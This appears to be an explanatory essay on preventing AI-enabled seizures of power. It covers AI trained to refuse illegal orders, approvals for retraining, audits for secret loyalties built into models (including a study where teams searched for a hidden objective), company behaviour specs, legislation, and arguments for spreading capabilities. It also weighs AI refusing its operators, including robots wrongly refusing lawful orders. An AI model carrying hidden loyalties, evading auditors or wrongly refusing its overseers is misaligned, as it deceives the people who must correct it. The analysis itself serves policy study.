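### AI that refuses illegal orders

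Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, get around a company's security or build a secret loyalty into an AI system. Such systems would not be fully aligned in the sense used here, since they would sometimes refuse to do what their operators intend.

The condition above does not seem to apply to this proposal. A soldier who refuses to storm a parliament risks his life, and his commander may be able to bribe him to obey, whereas a robot that engineers have trained to refuse would do so without a reward. If every armed robot refused, a president planning a coup would have no army.

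But someone could retrain the robots, so the limit lasts only as long as somebody who could stop the retraining has a reason to.

A ruler could also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, after the police had arrested many of the communist deputies and driven others into hiding. An AI that checked only whether orders were legal might have obeyed nearly all the orders that followed. Forethought accepts that it is unclear what an AI should do when two sides both claim to have the law on their side, and that building a secret loyalty into an AI might not be illegal. It tentatively suggests some simpler rules too, such as a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens.

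### Approvals, audits and rivals

One way to guard against retraining is to require several people to approve it. Forethought suggests the same for orders to large numbers of military robots, perhaps also letting a court veto those orders. This limit fails once the leader can replace the approvers with friends. Such rules also tend not to bind the person at the top. American crews need two people to launch a nuclear missile, but the president alone can decide to use nuclear weapons.

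Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded. The fourth could only use the model from outside, and it failed. Auditors therefore need this deeper access, which the company can refuse unless a law requires it.

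Several auditors are better than one if they work independently. If each of three has a 70% chance of finding a secret loyalty, all three will miss it only about 3% of the time. But if they all rely on the same company's AI for the analysis, and that AI has the same loyalty, they could all miss it. Forethought expects this to be a serious problem if one project is far ahead, because nobody else would understand as well as that project how to hide a loyalty. Finding a loyalty also helps only if someone can still act on the finding.

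Legislatures, courts and competing companies could protect themselves if they had AI about as good as the leader's. Unlike most auditors, they would have a strong reason of their own to resist a takeover. Forethought wants armies to buy from several AI developers for a similar reason, so that hidden loyalties in one developer's AI could not affect every weapon. This protection ends if the leading developer can cut off the others' access to AI. A parliament that rents its AI from a company could lose it within hours, so it would be safer with its own copy and data centre.

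Wide ownership of AI companies would stop protecting people once a group could ignore the courts. The Russian government broke up the oil company Yukos in the 2000s. A tribunal in The Hague awarded the company's shareholders $50 billion in 2014, but Russia hasn't paid.

Term limits are probably the weakest of these proposals. Meng finds that they matter much less than succession rules, and she thinks this is because they don't name a successor who would have a reason to enforce them. China's parliament removed the limit on Xi Jinping's presidency in 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2. When Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso tried to remove his in 2014, crowds burned down the parliament and he fled the country. The limit held because the crowds enforced it and the army wouldn't save him, but a ruler with loyal robots would have had nothing to fear from either. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds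 that leaders who get around the rules last longer than leaders who take power in coups.

None of these limits would restrain a group that already had decisive AI and could retrain it at will, but they could still prevent a group from reaching that position. Forethought thinks many leaders would take power only if they came across an easy opportunity, so even limits that a determined leader could remove might prevent most attempts.

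### What the companies have promised

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, contains the clearest statement against seizing power. Anthropic shares Forethought's worry about AI replacing people who might not cooperate, so it wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself" (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, *California Law Review*).

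OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists red lines that rule out using OpenAI's models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". The red lines don't mention coups. OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), but Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026) found the red lines unchanged.

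Both companies also want their models to accept correction. If Anthropic's leadership engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude is supposed to stop helping, but not to resist retraining. Under the October 2026 Spec, models should likewise support oversight and shutdown. Accepting correction is sensible while nobody can be sure a model's values are good. But it means a chief executive whose model refused to help him seize power could have it retrained, if nobody else at the company stopped him. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models, so it doesn't settle how a specialised internal model should behave.

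The companies can rewrite these documents whenever they like. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make Anthropic's constitution hard to amend, because a first attempt at such difficult questions will need many changes. Lawfare objects to the word "constitution", since a real one limits the ruler to protect the ruled. OpenAI changed its stated principles in April 2026, when Sam Altman published new ones (Altman, *Our principles*, 2026), which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compares with the company's 2018 charter. The new principles oppose concentrating power in a few companies, but OpenAI could drop that position in a later version.

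| Limit | Legally binding? | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No | OpenAI |
| Claude's constitution | No | Anthropic |
| Power of OpenAI's nonprofit to choose the company's directors | Yes | OpenAI and the nonprofit, subject to agreements with two states' attorneys general |
| Power of Anthropic's trust to choose most directors | Yes | A large enough majority of shareholders, under the rules Anthropic described in 2023 |
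| California's SB 53 | Yes | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding it |
| Three federal bills | Not yet law | Congress |

The two governance arrangements are harder to change, but they depend on people who might not use their powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that only OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint the company's directors. When this arrangement began in October 2025, the nonprofit's board and the company's board had nearly the same members. Even a willing board may fail if staff and investors side with the chief executive, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

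### What the law requires

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million, a small sum for a leading lab. The law's effect will depend partly on how California implements it, which the state is still deciding. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines these choices.

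Three federal bills would go further and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined in a November 2026 release from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might detect a secret loyalty in a model before it left the company. The White House has meanwhile told the leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

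Who pays or employs these evaluators matters a great deal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group ARI and others (2026) called for mandatory independent audits, because voluntary ones cover only what the companies allow.

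Anthropic's draft also doesn't address the danger of a small group controlling aligned AI. It would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A model that obeyed its developer's chief executive while he planned a coup might not meet any of these conditions.

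Government evaluators have the opposite weakness. The regulator in all three federal bills would be part of the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss. It could restrain a company's leaders as long as the president wanted it to, but it would be much less effective against a president working with a company, which is one of the two routes nonplus considers most likely. A president would find it harder to silence evaluators who also reported to both parties in Congress.

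### The case against spreading power

Measures that prevent a takeover could make other disasters more likely. AI-designed weapons could end up in many hands, and countries with AI of similar strength may each neglect safety to stay ahead, or attack before a rival overtakes them. Forethought accepts that a single central project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and better protect its models from theft.

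Some sharing may still be safer than none. Suppose a coup succeeds only if everyone who holds a dangerous capability goes along with it, and each holder has a 20% chance of doing so. Each also has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. With one holder, the total risk is about 21%. It falls to about 6% with two and 4% with three, then rises to about 10% with ten. If each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe were only 0.01%, six holders would be safest. These numbers are invented, and extra holders reduce the risk of a coup less if they are friends. But they illustrate why Forethought wants a few independent bodies to share the most dangerous capabilities, while the public gets most of the rest.

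The other worry is that an AI that refuses its operators gives power to whoever wrote its rules. OpenAI made a version of this argument in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It was reluctant to have models judge for themselves which orders deserve obedience, because that would make OpenAI the arbiter of morality. An elected president could reasonably ask why a company's employees should decide which of his orders are legitimate.

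This dispute has already begun. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. People may be glad or alarmed that a company could refuse, depending on whether they distrust the government or companies more. But the refusal didn't stop the government from looking for a more willing supplier.

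A legislature could instead write the rules for military AI, which would make them more legitimate and harder for a company or a president to change alone. It would also be safer if the AI could only refuse orders and never act on its own judgement, because whoever wrote its rules could then use it to block military action but not to start it. Even refusing orders could be disastrous, though. If an army's robots wrongly concluded that an order to resist an invasion was illegal, the country might lose the war before anyone could correct them.
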